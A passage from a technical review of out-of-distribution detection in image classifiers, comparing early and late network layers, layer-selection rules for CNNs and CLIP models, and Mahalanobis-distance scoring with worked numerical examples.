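Anyone who uses an early-layer density score should therefore test it on images that are plainer than the training data, such as those from a covered lens or an overexposed sensor. Good results on noise are weak evidence that the score will detect these images. In the CIFAR-10 network, layer 1 separated white noise perfectly but failed to flag the house numbers as unfamiliar.

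### Corruptions, new classes and distance from the training data

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested more networks and a different score. The energy score, normally computed from the logits, is

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ),

where a higher value signals an unfamiliar input. They applied the same formula to the activations aᵢ of every hidden layer. For each test they then reported the best hidden layer, and chose whether high or low energy should count as unfamiliar by looking at the OOD data. A real user could do neither, so these results show what a hidden layer could achieve with ideal choices.

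Even with those advantages, the hidden layers did not always detect unfamiliar images better than the logits. Guglielmo and Masana tested a residual network, an EfficientNet (a more recent convolutional design) and a vision transformer on four training sets each, for a total of twelve combinations. "Far" OOD data differed strongly from the training images in content, and "near" data contained new classes that resembled the familiar ones. The best hidden layer beat the logits in ten combinations on far data but in only six on near data. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, using the best hidden layer instead of the logits raised the AUROC from 0.872 to 0.980 on far data but lowered it from 0.888 to 0.814 on near data. The network and the score were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the unfamiliar images.

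Distance from the training data alone does not reliably predict which layer detects unfamiliar images best. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the residual network's best hidden layer did better than the logits on near data (0.867 against 0.825) but much worse on far data (0.761 against 0.909). The energy score may partly explain the weaker hidden-layer results. The largest activations dominate this score, and they have a clear meaning at the logits, where each unit stands for a class, but not in a hidden layer.

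Results were most consistent on corrupted images. Guglielmo and Masana took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the same kinds of image with noise, blur, fog and other damage. The best hidden layer beat the logits on all 19 types of corruption. Its AUROC was 0.830 for images with altered brightness, compared with 0.565 for the logits, and 0.997 for Gaussian noise, compared with 0.844. The first few layers were good candidates for detecting corruptions, while new classes were on average easier to detect in later layers. This fits the pattern in the 2020 table, since most corruptions alter fine texture and leave the object recognizable.

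The best layer also depends on how the image is corrupted. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) found this by adding different synthetic artefacts to medical images and measuring how far the images' activations were from the training activations at different depths. The paper recommends using several separate detectors at different depths instead of searching for one best layer.

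Sensitivity to corruption can also be a drawback. Suppose a wildlife camera should flag new species but accept slightly blurred pictures of known ones. A layer that responds strongly to blur will flag both. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) addresses this case, in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs are both degraded, and finds that the best layer for separating them depends on the type of damage. Blur mainly affects low-level features, while elastic distortion, which bends shapes, affects higher-level ones.

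### Large pretrained models

Early layers seem worse at detecting unfamiliar images in the large pretrained models that Meza De la Jara and colleagues measured. They used ImageNet as the familiar data and four collections of plants and animals, scenes and textures as the unfamiliar data. At each layer, they used the highest class probability as the score. For models without a classifier, such as CLIP, they computed class probabilities by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of the class names.

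The final layer was usually the best, but the pattern depended on the architecture and on the training objective:

- In CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, detection improved steadily with depth. In CLIP RN50, a convolutional network with the same training objective, some early layers brought gains.
- Perception Encoder, also trained to match images with text, showed the same steady rise as CLIP's transformer.
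- DINOv2 had a lower false-positive rate at layer 3, an isolated improvement.
- MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, and MoCo v3, which learns to match different views of the same image, gained only slightly from middle layers.

The class probabilities help to explain these differences. In transformers trained on class labels, and in MAE, the early layers gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes, and the predictions became confident only near the end. With 1,000 classes, the highest probability in those early layers is close to 0.001 for both familiar and unfamiliar images, so the score barely differs between them. In CLIP, the probabilities changed more gradually across layers. Its layers also differed more from one another than those of the supervised models, but they often predicted the same class. These properties explain why averaging the scores of several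 layers worked best for CLIP.

Training a model to match images with text does not guarantee this behaviour. SigLIP 2 has a similar objective to CLIP, but its probabilities stayed nearly flat at every depth. Size also matters, since averaging helped CLIP's two smaller transformers far more than the larger ViT-L/14. The flat probabilities may partly result from reading every layer through the final layer's output head, and a density or distance computed on the same activations might detect unfamiliar images better.

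Meza De la Jara and colleagues also checked which concepts each layer of CLIP ViT-B/16 represents. Colours and textures were most prominent in layers 2 to 5, and objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, three of the same researchers (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) then found the combination of layers that would have separated each test image best. For ViT-B/16, these combinations often included early and middle layers, especially when the unfamiliar images were textures. For ViT-B/32, which divides the image into larger patches, the combinations used mostly late layers. Because the researchers used the test labels to find these combinations, some layers will have looked useful by chance. Still, the best layers can evidently differ between two versions of CLIP with different patch sizes.

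Medical images are the clearest exception to the final layer's advantage. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of score to UniMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. Early layers worked best for microscope slides of tissue, where the shifts are mostly in texture, and middle layers worked best for brain MRI, where anatomy matters more. The final layer was best for neither, even though the projection used to read every layer had been trained on the final layer.

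UniMedCLIP's final layer also reversed the ranking on scans far from the brain MRI data, with an AUROC of 0.086, so reading a late layer does not prevent the problem seen with the house numbers. The model's training mattered too. BioMedCLIP, which has the same ViT-B/16 architecture, had a final-layer AUROC of 0.904 on brain CT scans, against 0.552 for UniMedCLIP. For tissue slides close to the training data, no method that Rai and colleagues tested on UniMedCLIP had an AUROC above 0.546, including those that combined several layers, so a better choice of layer may not help when unfamiliar slides differ only subtly from familiar ones.

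### Output scores and the last hidden layer

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores computed from the output or the last hidden layer. Their study helps a user decide whether to look beyond the output, though it does not test earlier layers. They used VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, and a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on each dataset. The training sets were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 with different labels, and TinyImageNet. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the training set in CLIP's representation. In each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically tied with the best.

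| What the score should detect | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own errors on familiar data | Output probabilities | Output probabilities |
| Near OOD data | Mostly logits | No consistent winner |
| Middle group | Mostly the last hidden layer, with energy also competitive | Mostly reconstruction error in the last hidden layer |
| Far OOD data | Last hidden layer | Mixed, often residuals in the last hidden layer |

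The last-hidden-layer scores that worked for VGG-13 compared an input with typical activations for each class, the boundaries between classes, or nearby training examples. Those that worked for the transformer more often measured how much of an activation lay outside the main directions in the training activations.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse. In VGG-13, the class means and output weights were closely aligned, so distance to a class mean helped detect unfamiliar images. The transformers were much less collapsed. Across pairs of trained models, differences in collapse correlated with differences in how the 22 scores ranked, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. These correlations do not prove that collapse causes the ranking, but they remained significant after controlling for accuracy on familiar data.

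They then tried to predict which scores would work well on a new network from its collapse measurements alone. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, another convolutional network, without using any OOD data for the new model. The predictor shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for each network. They measured success by regret, the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22. Average regret was 0.93 on near data and 0.50 on far data, compared with 2.08 and 2.57 for the best single score used everywhere.

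Those figures make the predictor look more useful than it is, because a list of eight scores has eight chances to contain a good one. Random shortlists of the same size had a regret of 1.46 on near data and 1.43 on far data. The collapse measurements helped, but by less than it appears when the shortlist is compared with a single score, and the user still has to choose from the list. For transformers and for a set of ImageNet models, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones. Collapse can guide the choice for similar convolutional networks, but there is little evidence that it helps for other models.

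### Conditions that favour early layers

**Type of shift.** Early layers are most promising for detecting sensor noise, blur, a change of stain on a tissue slide, or other changes in texture. Detecting images from a camera mounted sideways calls for a deeper layer in a convolutional network. An early-layer density score could rank images that are plainer than the training images as the most familiar of all. The output probabilities are the place to start for catching the model's mistakes on ordinary inputs.

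A hidden layer is more likely to improve on the logits when the unfamiliar images differ strongly from the training images. A dog-breed classifier that may be shown an unknown breed is closer to the tests on images similar to the training data, where the best hidden layer did worse than the logits half the time, even with ideal choices. How far a dataset is from the training data depends on the training set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier place SVHN in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR, but in the far group for one trained on TinyImageNet.

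Which layers detect unfamiliar images best depends on the network's architecture. Results from a perceptron do not carry over to a convolutional network, where each unit in the first layers processes only a small patch of the image. Even a transformer's patch size can change which layers are useful. A result from the same model is a much better guide than one from the same broad family.

With an ordinary confidence score and everyday photographs, the final layer of a large pretrained model is the sensible first choice. The case for earlier layers is stronger when the user's images differ from the pretraining images. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the layers of pretrained vision transformers to classify images, and found that this mismatch was the main reason deeper layers performed worse. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers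 for OOD generalization* (2025) also found that classifiers built on intermediate layers often performed better on shifted data than those built on the last hidden layer.

Both studies measured classification rather than detection. The 2025 paper attributes the better accuracy of intermediate layers to their lower sensitivity to the shift, but a detector needs a layer that responds to the shift. A layer that is useful for classifying a cat drawn in an unfamiliar style may therefore be poor for detecting the change of style.

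## Choosing a layer without examples of unfamiliar data

The best layer depends on the kind of unfamiliar input, but a user usually has to choose a layer before any such input arrives. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas trained 18-layer residual networks to recognize fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays that showed no medical devices. They then measured how far the activations for X-rays with pacemakers lay from the training activations after each of the network's operations. This distance detected the pacemaker X-rays best after operation 51, with an AUROC of 0.751. In networks trained only on men's X-rays, women's X-rays were easiest to detect after operation 44, with an AUROC of 0.722. At the last hidden layer, the two AUROCs were only 0.571 and 0.556.

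The two sets of networks had different training data, which may explain part of the difference in depth. But even in networks with identical training data, grey squares and white rings pasted onto the scans were easiest to detect at different depths, and layer weights fitted to one artefact made the other harder to detect. A rule that uses only familiar data returns the same layer for squares as for rings, so it cannot always return the best one. At most, it can find a layer that works reasonably well for many shifts.

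The simplest rule is to fix a late layer in advance. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a comparison of detection methods, did this with a method that normally weights several layers, because setting the weights properly requires OOD examples. *Catalyst* (2026), which describes a newer detector, offers some support for late layers. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, the detector's activation statistic overlapped heavily for familiar and unfamiliar images in the first three stages and separated them better in the last. The same was true of every architecture and OOD dataset tested. On the X-rays, however, the last hidden layer was barely better than guessing.

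### How tuning on OOD data inflates results

Another option is to borrow an OOD dataset and keep the layer that detects it best. If the same dataset then appears in the final test, the result will be too high for two reasons. The first is chance. If a network has 50 layers, all with a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 50 measurements will average about 0.745. (Errors in neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real effect is smaller.) More test images reduce this error. The second reason is that the chosen layer suits the shift in the borrowed dataset and may not suit others, which more test images do not fix.

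In an early example, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) looked for the "optimal OOD discernment layer", where familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are easiest to separate. Their detector, a one-class support vector machine, does not need OOD samples, as the abstract states, because it learns a boundary around the training activations. But their algorithm for choosing the layer does need them. It fits a detector at every layer, measures each one's error on familiar test images and an OOD dataset, and keeps the layer with the lowest error.

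The OOD dataset was FashionMNIST for the network trained on handwritten digits and TinyImageNet for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both datasets and the familiar test images used to choose the layer also appear in the paper's results.

Abdelzad and colleagues anticipated the objection. In their residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer had the lowest error on each of the four OOD datasets they used to choose a layer. The table gives the FPR@95, where lower is better.

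| Unfamiliar images | Maximum softmax probability | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (used to choose the layer) | 36.2% | 7.9% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 27.8% | 2.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 30.0% | 7.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 21.2% | 4.4% |

The gains on the other three datasets are about as large as the gain on TinyImageNet, so leakage cannot explain most of the improvement. But the four datasets are not very diverse. Three consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which may leave traces that one layer detects in all three. The best layer also changed with the training data, from the thirteenth to the ninth when the same architecture was trained on CIFAR-100. An optional step that slightly alters each input reduced the figure for TinyImageNet further, to 5.5%, but the size of the alteration was tuned on a fifth of each OOD dataset.

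The score matters as well as the layer. The one-class detector had an AUROC of 0.987 on the house numbers, where Postels and colleagues' early-layer density scores had been misleading.

Later work found that the best layers can vary much more. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, fitted weights for the four blocks of a residual network on one OOD dataset at a time. The weights favoured shallow blocks for some shifts in one medical benchmark, middle blocks in another, and deep blocks for ImageNet. Even two collections of new classes that resemble those in ImageNet produced different weights. Krumpl and colleagues accept that fitting weights this way can help if the OOD examples represent what the system will encounter, but the result may not hold for other data.

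*Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) cites two earlier studies showing that tuning a detector on an out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set biases it towards that set. It therefore tested only versions of its detector that needed no such tuning, one using the penultimate layer and one adding up all layers with equal weight. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned detectors using only the network's own training data. Their approach consistently beat simpler alternatives for detectors with many adjustable parameters, and performed about as well as those alternatives for detectors with few.

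A user who has some plausible examples of unfamiliar data can use them to choose the layer. But if the user chooses the layer using blurred images, the test should use other shifts, such as new classes or a different camera.

### Probabilistic skip connections

Jimenez and Katzfuss choose a layer using only labelled familiar data. They attach a new output model directly to that layer, bypassing the later ones, and call the attachment a probabilistic skip connection. Ideally, the layer would satisfy the following condition for any two inputs x and x′:

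L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′).

Here d measures how different the inputs are in meaning, h(x) is the layer's representation of x, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The left-hand inequality requires sensitivity: inputs that differ must have different representations, which rules out feature collapse. The right-hand inequality requires smoothness: similar inputs must have similar representations. Since d is not known for real images, Jimenez and Katzfuss replace the two requirements with quantities they can measure:

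1. At each layer, divide the within-class variance by the total variance, adding up the variances of all the units. A low ratio indicates neural collapse and serves as a warning of lost sensitivity.
2. At each layer, find the mean activation of each class, assign every validation image to the class with the nearest mean, and record the accuracy. High accuracy stands in for smoothness.
3. Keep only the layers whose variance ratio is above 0.2.
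4. Of these, take the layer with the highest accuracy. If the ratio is very close to 0.2, take the layers just before and just after the collapse and join their activations.
5. Project the activations onto a smaller number of dimensions.
6. Fit a new output model to the result.

Suppose a network has five hidden layers with these invented values:

| Layer | Variance ratio | Nearest-mean accuracy | Ratio above 0.2? |
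|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 45% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.62 | 71% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.34 | 93% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.12 | 95% | No |
| 5 | 0.04 | 95% | No |

Layers 4 and 5 are the most accurate, but their ratios are too low. Of the remaining three, layer 3 has the highest accuracy, so the rule selects it. If layer 3's ratio were 0.21 instead of 0.34, the procedure would allow joining layers 3 and 4.

The projection is needed because convolutional layers can be very large. In the 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the selected layer has 131,072 activations, so their full covariance matrix would have about 17 billion entries. Jimenez and Katzfuss therefore ignore covariances between channels. They compress the channels and the positions within each channel separately, using a Tucker decomposition, which extends principal component analysis to arrays with more than two dimensions. They recommend the smallest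 projection that leaves the variance ratio and the accuracy roughly unchanged.

The new output model has two parts. One fits a normal distribution to each class, so a low density marks an input as unfamiliar. The other is a linear classifier that predicts the class and accounts for uncertainty in its weights.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The rule can work only if some layer is accurate before it collapses, as several were in the 50-layer residual network described earlier. The selected layer had a variance ratio of 0.28 and an accuracy of 95%. Projection raised the variance ratio to 0.50 and lowered the accuracy to 94%.

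Jimenez and Katzfuss measured the effect on predictions with Wide-ResNet-28-10, another residual network, over ten splits of the CIFAR-10 training data. The table includes a version retrained with spectral normalization, the usual remedy for feature collapse.

| Network | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| With skip connection | 95.8% | 0.136 | 0.005 |
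| Retrained with spectral normalization | 96.0% | 0.153 | 0.022 |

The skip connection reduced calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, from 2.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The network also made about 20 more mistakes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. That tradeoff is good if people act on the probabilities, but not if only the predicted label matters.

It is less clear that the earlier layer caused the improvement. The skip connection changes both the layer and the output model, and the comparison does not include the new output model fitted to the last hidden layer, so refitting the output might have improved calibration on its own. The figures also cover only familiar images. The paper's one test of OOD detection used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, so it does not show whether the selected CIFAR-10 layers detect unfamiliar photographs.

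### The 0.2 cutoff and sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs

The cutoff comes from Rangamani and colleagues, who used it to describe where collapse begins. They did not derive it from the point where detection fails, and Jimenez and Katzfuss do not report results for other values. In the invented example, a cutoff of 0.1 would select layer 4, while a cutoff of 0.4 would select layer 2 and reduce accuracy from 93% to 71%.

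The cutoff could matter as much in real networks. For the four combinations of network and dataset that Jimenez and Katzfuss list, the selected layers have variance ratios of 0.26, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.73. A cutoff of 0.3 would have ruled out three of them. Anyone using the rule should therefore try several cutoffs and check whether the selected layer changes. Caution is also needed because the ratio depends on how the activations are processed, as the jump from 0.28 to 0.50 after projection shows.

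A more basic problem is that the ratio is an average over familiar inputs, but the condition with L₁ must hold for every pair of inputs, including a cat and a mouse.

For example, a layer might have two units. The first is close to −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. The second measures background brightness and is equally likely to be −1 or +1 for either animal. Each unit has a variance of about 1, and only the second varies within a class, so the ratio is about 0.5 and the layer easily passes. But if a mouse on a fairly ordinary background produces −1 and 0.9, it looks like a cat, because the layer is sensitive to brightness but not to the features that distinguish a mouse.

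The rule can also reject a useful layer. Suppose the second unit records tail length instead, with the same spread for cats and dogs, and the mouse scores 5, which is five standard deviations from the average. Multiplying this unit by 0.3 leaves the mouse five standard deviations away, so a detector that accounts for the spread in each direction would work just as well. But the ratio falls to about 0.08, so the rule discards the layer.

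Choosing the most accurate remaining layer also favours later layers. This makes sense when the new output model has to predict the class as well as detect unfamiliar inputs. It is less suitable for detecting noise or blur, which the first few layers often detected better in Guglielmo and Masana's tests. If no layer collapses, as may happen with many classes, the rule selects the most accurate layer overall, which may well be the last hidden layer.

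### The entropy rule

Meza De la Jara and colleagues use a different rule for CLIP, which selects a combination of layers and needs no labelled images. The score at each layer is again the highest class probability. For a combination of layers C, they average the scores:

S(x; C) = (1/|C|) Σ S_ℓ(x), summed over the layers ℓ in C.

They compute this average for a set of unlabelled familiar images and sort the results into a histogram. If p_b is the share of images in bin b, the entropy of the histogram is

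H(C) = −Σ p_b log p_b.

The rule selects the combination with the lowest H, which measures how widely the scores of many images are spread, not the predictive entropy of a single image. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0 if all the scores fall into one bin and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. The idea is that unfamiliar images are easier to distinguish when the scores for familiar images are tightly grouped.

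Every combination includes the final layer and has at most five layers. A 12-layer model has 562 such combinations, and searching them took about 50 seconds on one graphics card.

The paper's abstract gives gains of up to 10% on images far from the training data and over 7% on images near it, compared with the best methods that need no training. The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. In the table, the final-layer baseline is maximum concept matching, which uses the same score at the last layer only. The stronger baseline is SeTAR, which simplifies some of CLIP's weight matrices. In the first two rows, SeTAR also uses a score that accounts for individual image patches.

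| Familiar data and test | Measure | Final layer | SeTAR | Entropy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, far (four datasets) | FPR@95, lower is better | 42.3% | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| Pascal VOC (six datasets) | FPR@95, lower is better | 40.2% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet, near (two datasets) | AUROC, higher is better | 0.681 | 0.726 | 0.757 |

The gain of over 7% on near images is the 7.6-point increase over the final layer, while the increase over SeTAR is 3.1 points. With the entropy rule, the detector still accepted about 75% of the near unfamiliar images at the standard threshold. The rule did slightly worse than SeTAR on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

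Adding intermediate layers to three CLIP models reduced FPR@95 by 3.5, 11.6 and 16.6 percentage points, and the average roughly matches the 10% figure. For the larger ViT-L/14, the reduction was less than 0.1 points.

Results also varied between datasets. With CLIP ViT-B/16, FPR@95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a dataset of scene images. A combination chosen from familiar data alone can therefore perform worse than the final layer on some kinds of unfamiliar data.

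Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that layer combinations with lower entropy tended to have lower false-positive rates, especially among combinations of only a few layers. The entropy rule also performed best of the seven selection methods they compared, but choosing layers at random did about as well on average, with much more variation. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging several layers, and the entropy rule mainly makes a poor combination less likely.

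Low entropy can also be misleading. Suppose the final layer's scores for familiar images are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and the histogram has bins of width 0.1. The scores fill eight bins, so the entropy is 3 bits. If these scores are averaged with those of a layer that gives every image 0.2, the new scores run from 0.2 to 0.6 and fill only four bins. The entropy falls to 2 bits, but the ranking of the images stays the same. Stretching the bins to fit each combination's range would prevent this, but one extreme score could then widen the bins and push most of the other scores into a few of them, which also lowers the entropy.

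### What each rule assumes

| | Probabilistic skip connection | Entropy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Labelled training and validation images | Unlabelled familiar images and the class names |
| Model | A trained classifier with accessible activations | A model like CLIP, with a meaningful score at each layer |
| What it selects | Usually one layer | A combination that includes the final layer |
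| Main assumption | A layer that preserves differences within familiar classes also preserves those that mark unfamiliar inputs | If familiar images have similar scores, unfamiliar images will have different ones |
| Typical failure | The layer preserves the wrong differences | Familiar and unfamiliar images have equally similar scores |

The skip connection requires variation among familiar representations, while the entropy rule favours little variation among familiar scores. These assumptions are compatible because representations can differ widely and still produce similar scores, but evidence for one rule is not evidence for the other. Both papers tested only image models, so their results do not support using either rule to choose a layer in a language model.

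A compromise is to use stand-in examples unrelated to the test data to choose layers. De la Jara and colleagues collected 5,078 web images of subjects outside the familiar classes and trained a small network on them to choose a combination of CLIP layers for each new image. Its average FPR@95 on the four far datasets was 18.9%, compared with 30.7% for the entropy rule. Using the same web images to choose one fixed combination gave 34.6%, so the advantage came mainly from choosing separately for each image. When they trained the network on crops of familiar images instead, the figure was 26.7%.

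The web and test images were all ordinary pictures, so these results may not apply to images from a faulty sensor or a new scanner. The skip connection favours layers that classify well, and the entropy rule always includes the final layer, so neither is designed to find an early layer that responds to such faults. Where such faults are a known risk, a separate early-layer detector, tested on simulated faults, is safer than either rule.

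## Turning one layer's activations into an uncertainty score

A layer produces hundreds or thousands of activations for each input, but a monitor needs one number. The usual approach is to learn which activations the training data produce at that layer, then score a new input by how far its activations depart from them. The network itself stays unchanged, and the procedure is much the same for every score:

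1. Run the training set through the trained network and store the chosen layer's activations.
2. If the layer is large, reduce the activations to a few hundred dimensions.
3. Fit a model of typical activations, such as a mean for each class and a covariance matrix.
4. Score familiar inputs that the network did not train on, and set the threshold so that, say, 95% of them fall below it.
5. Score each new input in the same way and flag it if it exceeds the threshold.

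*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold from the reference data's own distances instead. If the network trained on those data, the threshold is likely to be too low, because a network usually places its training inputs closer together than new inputs from the same source.

### Pooling and principal components

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the best-known score of this kind. The method first applies average pooling to convolutional layers, replacing each channel with its mean over all positions in the image. This reduces a layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions from 65,536 numbers to 64.

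Pooling discards where an activation occurred and can hide a small anomaly. Suppose a foreign object raises one channel by 10 at 16 of the 1,024 positions. The channel's mean rises by only 0.16, which is hard to notice if the mean normally varies by 0.2 between familiar images. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) scores each position separately, which avoids this problem in networks that label every part of an image. *COMBOOD* (2026) tried keeping extreme values instead. This was fast and worked well on many images far from the training data, but poorly on images similar to it.

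Reducing a layer to its main principal components (principal component analysis, or PCA) carries a different risk, because a direction with little variance may be the one that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested this on the last hidden layer of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier was 94.1% accurate using only the first nine of 512 components, the same as with all of them, and 20.5% accurate using the other 503. But those 503 were better for detecting unfamiliar images, in this case house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.88 for the first nine.

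A user who checked only classification accuracy would have concluded that nine components were enough. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) instead keeps the components with the smallest variance, on the grounds that defects are subtle. Trying several numbers of components on simulated faults is safer than assuming that either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance components can be dropped. The Tucker projection from the previous section also favours high-variance directions, so it too risks discarding useful low-variance ones.

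### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues' score measures how many standard deviations an input lies from the nearest class, taking correlations between units into account. If z is the new input's activation vector, μ_c is the mean for class c and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D²(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

To estimate Σ, subtract each training activation's class mean and compute the covariance of what remains. Along the principal directions of Σ, the distance to a class mean is simply a sum,

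D² = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ,

where yᵢ is the deviation in direction i and λᵢ is the variance there. A small deviation therefore counts heavily if familiar inputs hardly vary in that direction.

Sharing one covariance matrix is partly a practical choice. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that individual classes often have too few examples to estimate their own matrix reliably. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class, which is too few for an invertible covariance matrix in 512 dimensions.

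Lee and colleagues tested the score on a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The score from the last hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for maximum softmax probability. Their full method reached 0.991, but it also required small changes to each input, scores from several layers and tuning on 1,000 images from each dataset. When they tuned on deliberately perturbed familiar images instead of house numbers, the AUROC fell to 0.955.

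They justified the score by showing that a softmax classifier gives the same probabilities as a model in which every class is a normal distribution with the same covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the score probably works for a different reason. When they replaced the ten class means with a single overall mean, the AUROC was still 0.939. The signal came mostly from directions that contribute little to classification. One would also look in those directions for the features that distinguish a mouse from a cat.

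### What shrinkage does to the distance

The two-dimensional experiment described earlier did not show whether the later layers had destroyed the second coordinate or only shrunk it. The Mahalanobis distance behaves very differently in these two cases.

Suppose the training activations are centred at zero and have a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of two independent axes. For a test point at (0.3, 3.0),

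D² = (0.3/0.3)² + (3.0/0.3)² = 1 + 100 = 101.

If the activations are normally distributed, 95% of familiar points have a squared distance below 6, so the test point is clearly unfamiliar. If a later layer keeps only the first axis, the distance falls to 1, and a score computed from that layer alone cannot recover the difference.

Now suppose the later layer keeps both axes but divides the second by 1,000. The test point moves to (0.3, 0.003) and would look like a familiar point in a plot. But the standard deviation on the second axis also falls, from 0.3 to 0.0003, so the point is still ten standard deviations away and D² is still 101. The same is true of any invertible linear map A, which turns z − μ into A(z − μ) and Σ into AΣAᵀ:

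(A(z − μ))ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A(z − μ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Visible contraction is therefore not proof of lost information.

In practice, the shrunken direction can still disappear. Inverting Σ means dividing by very small variances, which is numerically unstable, so programs often add a constant λ to every variance. This is covariance regularization. Before the shrinkage, λ = 0.0001 hardly matters, because the variance on each axis is 0.09. Afterwards, the variance on the second axis is only 0.00000009, and the constant swamps it:

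| λ | D² before shrinkage | D² after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.000001 | 101 | 9.3 |
| 0.0001 | 100.9 | 1.1 |

Numerical noise has a similar effect. If rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to the shrunken axis, the second term averages about 2 for the test point and 1 for familiar points, instead of 100 and 1. A smaller λ can reverse the effect of regularization, but rounding noise cannot be removed afterward. Anyone using this score should therefore store activations at high precision and check whether the results change with λ.

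### Vector length and distances to other classes

The Mahalanobis score works much better on some networks than others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of the difference to the length of the activation vectors. If activations followed the fitted normal distributions, their lengths would vary little in a layer with hundreds of units. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes. Longer vectors had larger distances whether or not the image was familiar, so unfamiliar images with short vectors went undetected.

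To fix this, they divide every activation vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance. On NINCO, a set of images outside the ImageNet classes, this reduced SwinV2-B's FPR@95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 ImageNet models and five unfamiliar datasets, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and only three models got worse. Two of those three were vision transformers whose vector lengths were already close to what the normal distribution predicts.

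Normalization also helped with very plain images, which often produce short vectors. With one CLIP-based model, the original score failed 14 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images, and the normalized score failed none. These tests used the last hidden layer, so they do not show whether normalization would correct the reversed rankings of early-layer densities.

Normalization can discard a useful signal. In a ReLU network, activations can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data, and normalization removes that growth. To check whether normalization is needed, a user can draw random vectors from the fitted normal distributions and compare their lengths with those of the real activations. Much more variation in the real lengths suggests that the unnormalized distance is unreliable. So do variances that differ greatly from class to class, because a single covariance matrix then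 fits few classes well.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add information about the other classes. A familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar one is more likely to be moderately far from all of them. Their uncertainty score, with the sign reversed so that higher means less familiar, is

min_c D_c² − α Var_c(D_c²),

where D_c² is the squared distance to class c and α sets the weight of the variance. If an image's squared distances to four classes are 1, 9, 9 and 9, their variance is 12. For an image with distances of 4, 6, 6 and 6, it is 0.75, so the score rises for the second image relative to the first.

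On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the variance term raised the AUROC of the normalized distance from 0.878 to 0.886 and reduced FPR@95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance alone had an AUROC of only 0.599. AUROC rose by about 0.012 for two of the networks but by 0.003 for the third, whose last hidden layer has 768 units for 1,000 classes, too few for the class means to be spread as evenly as the theory assumes.

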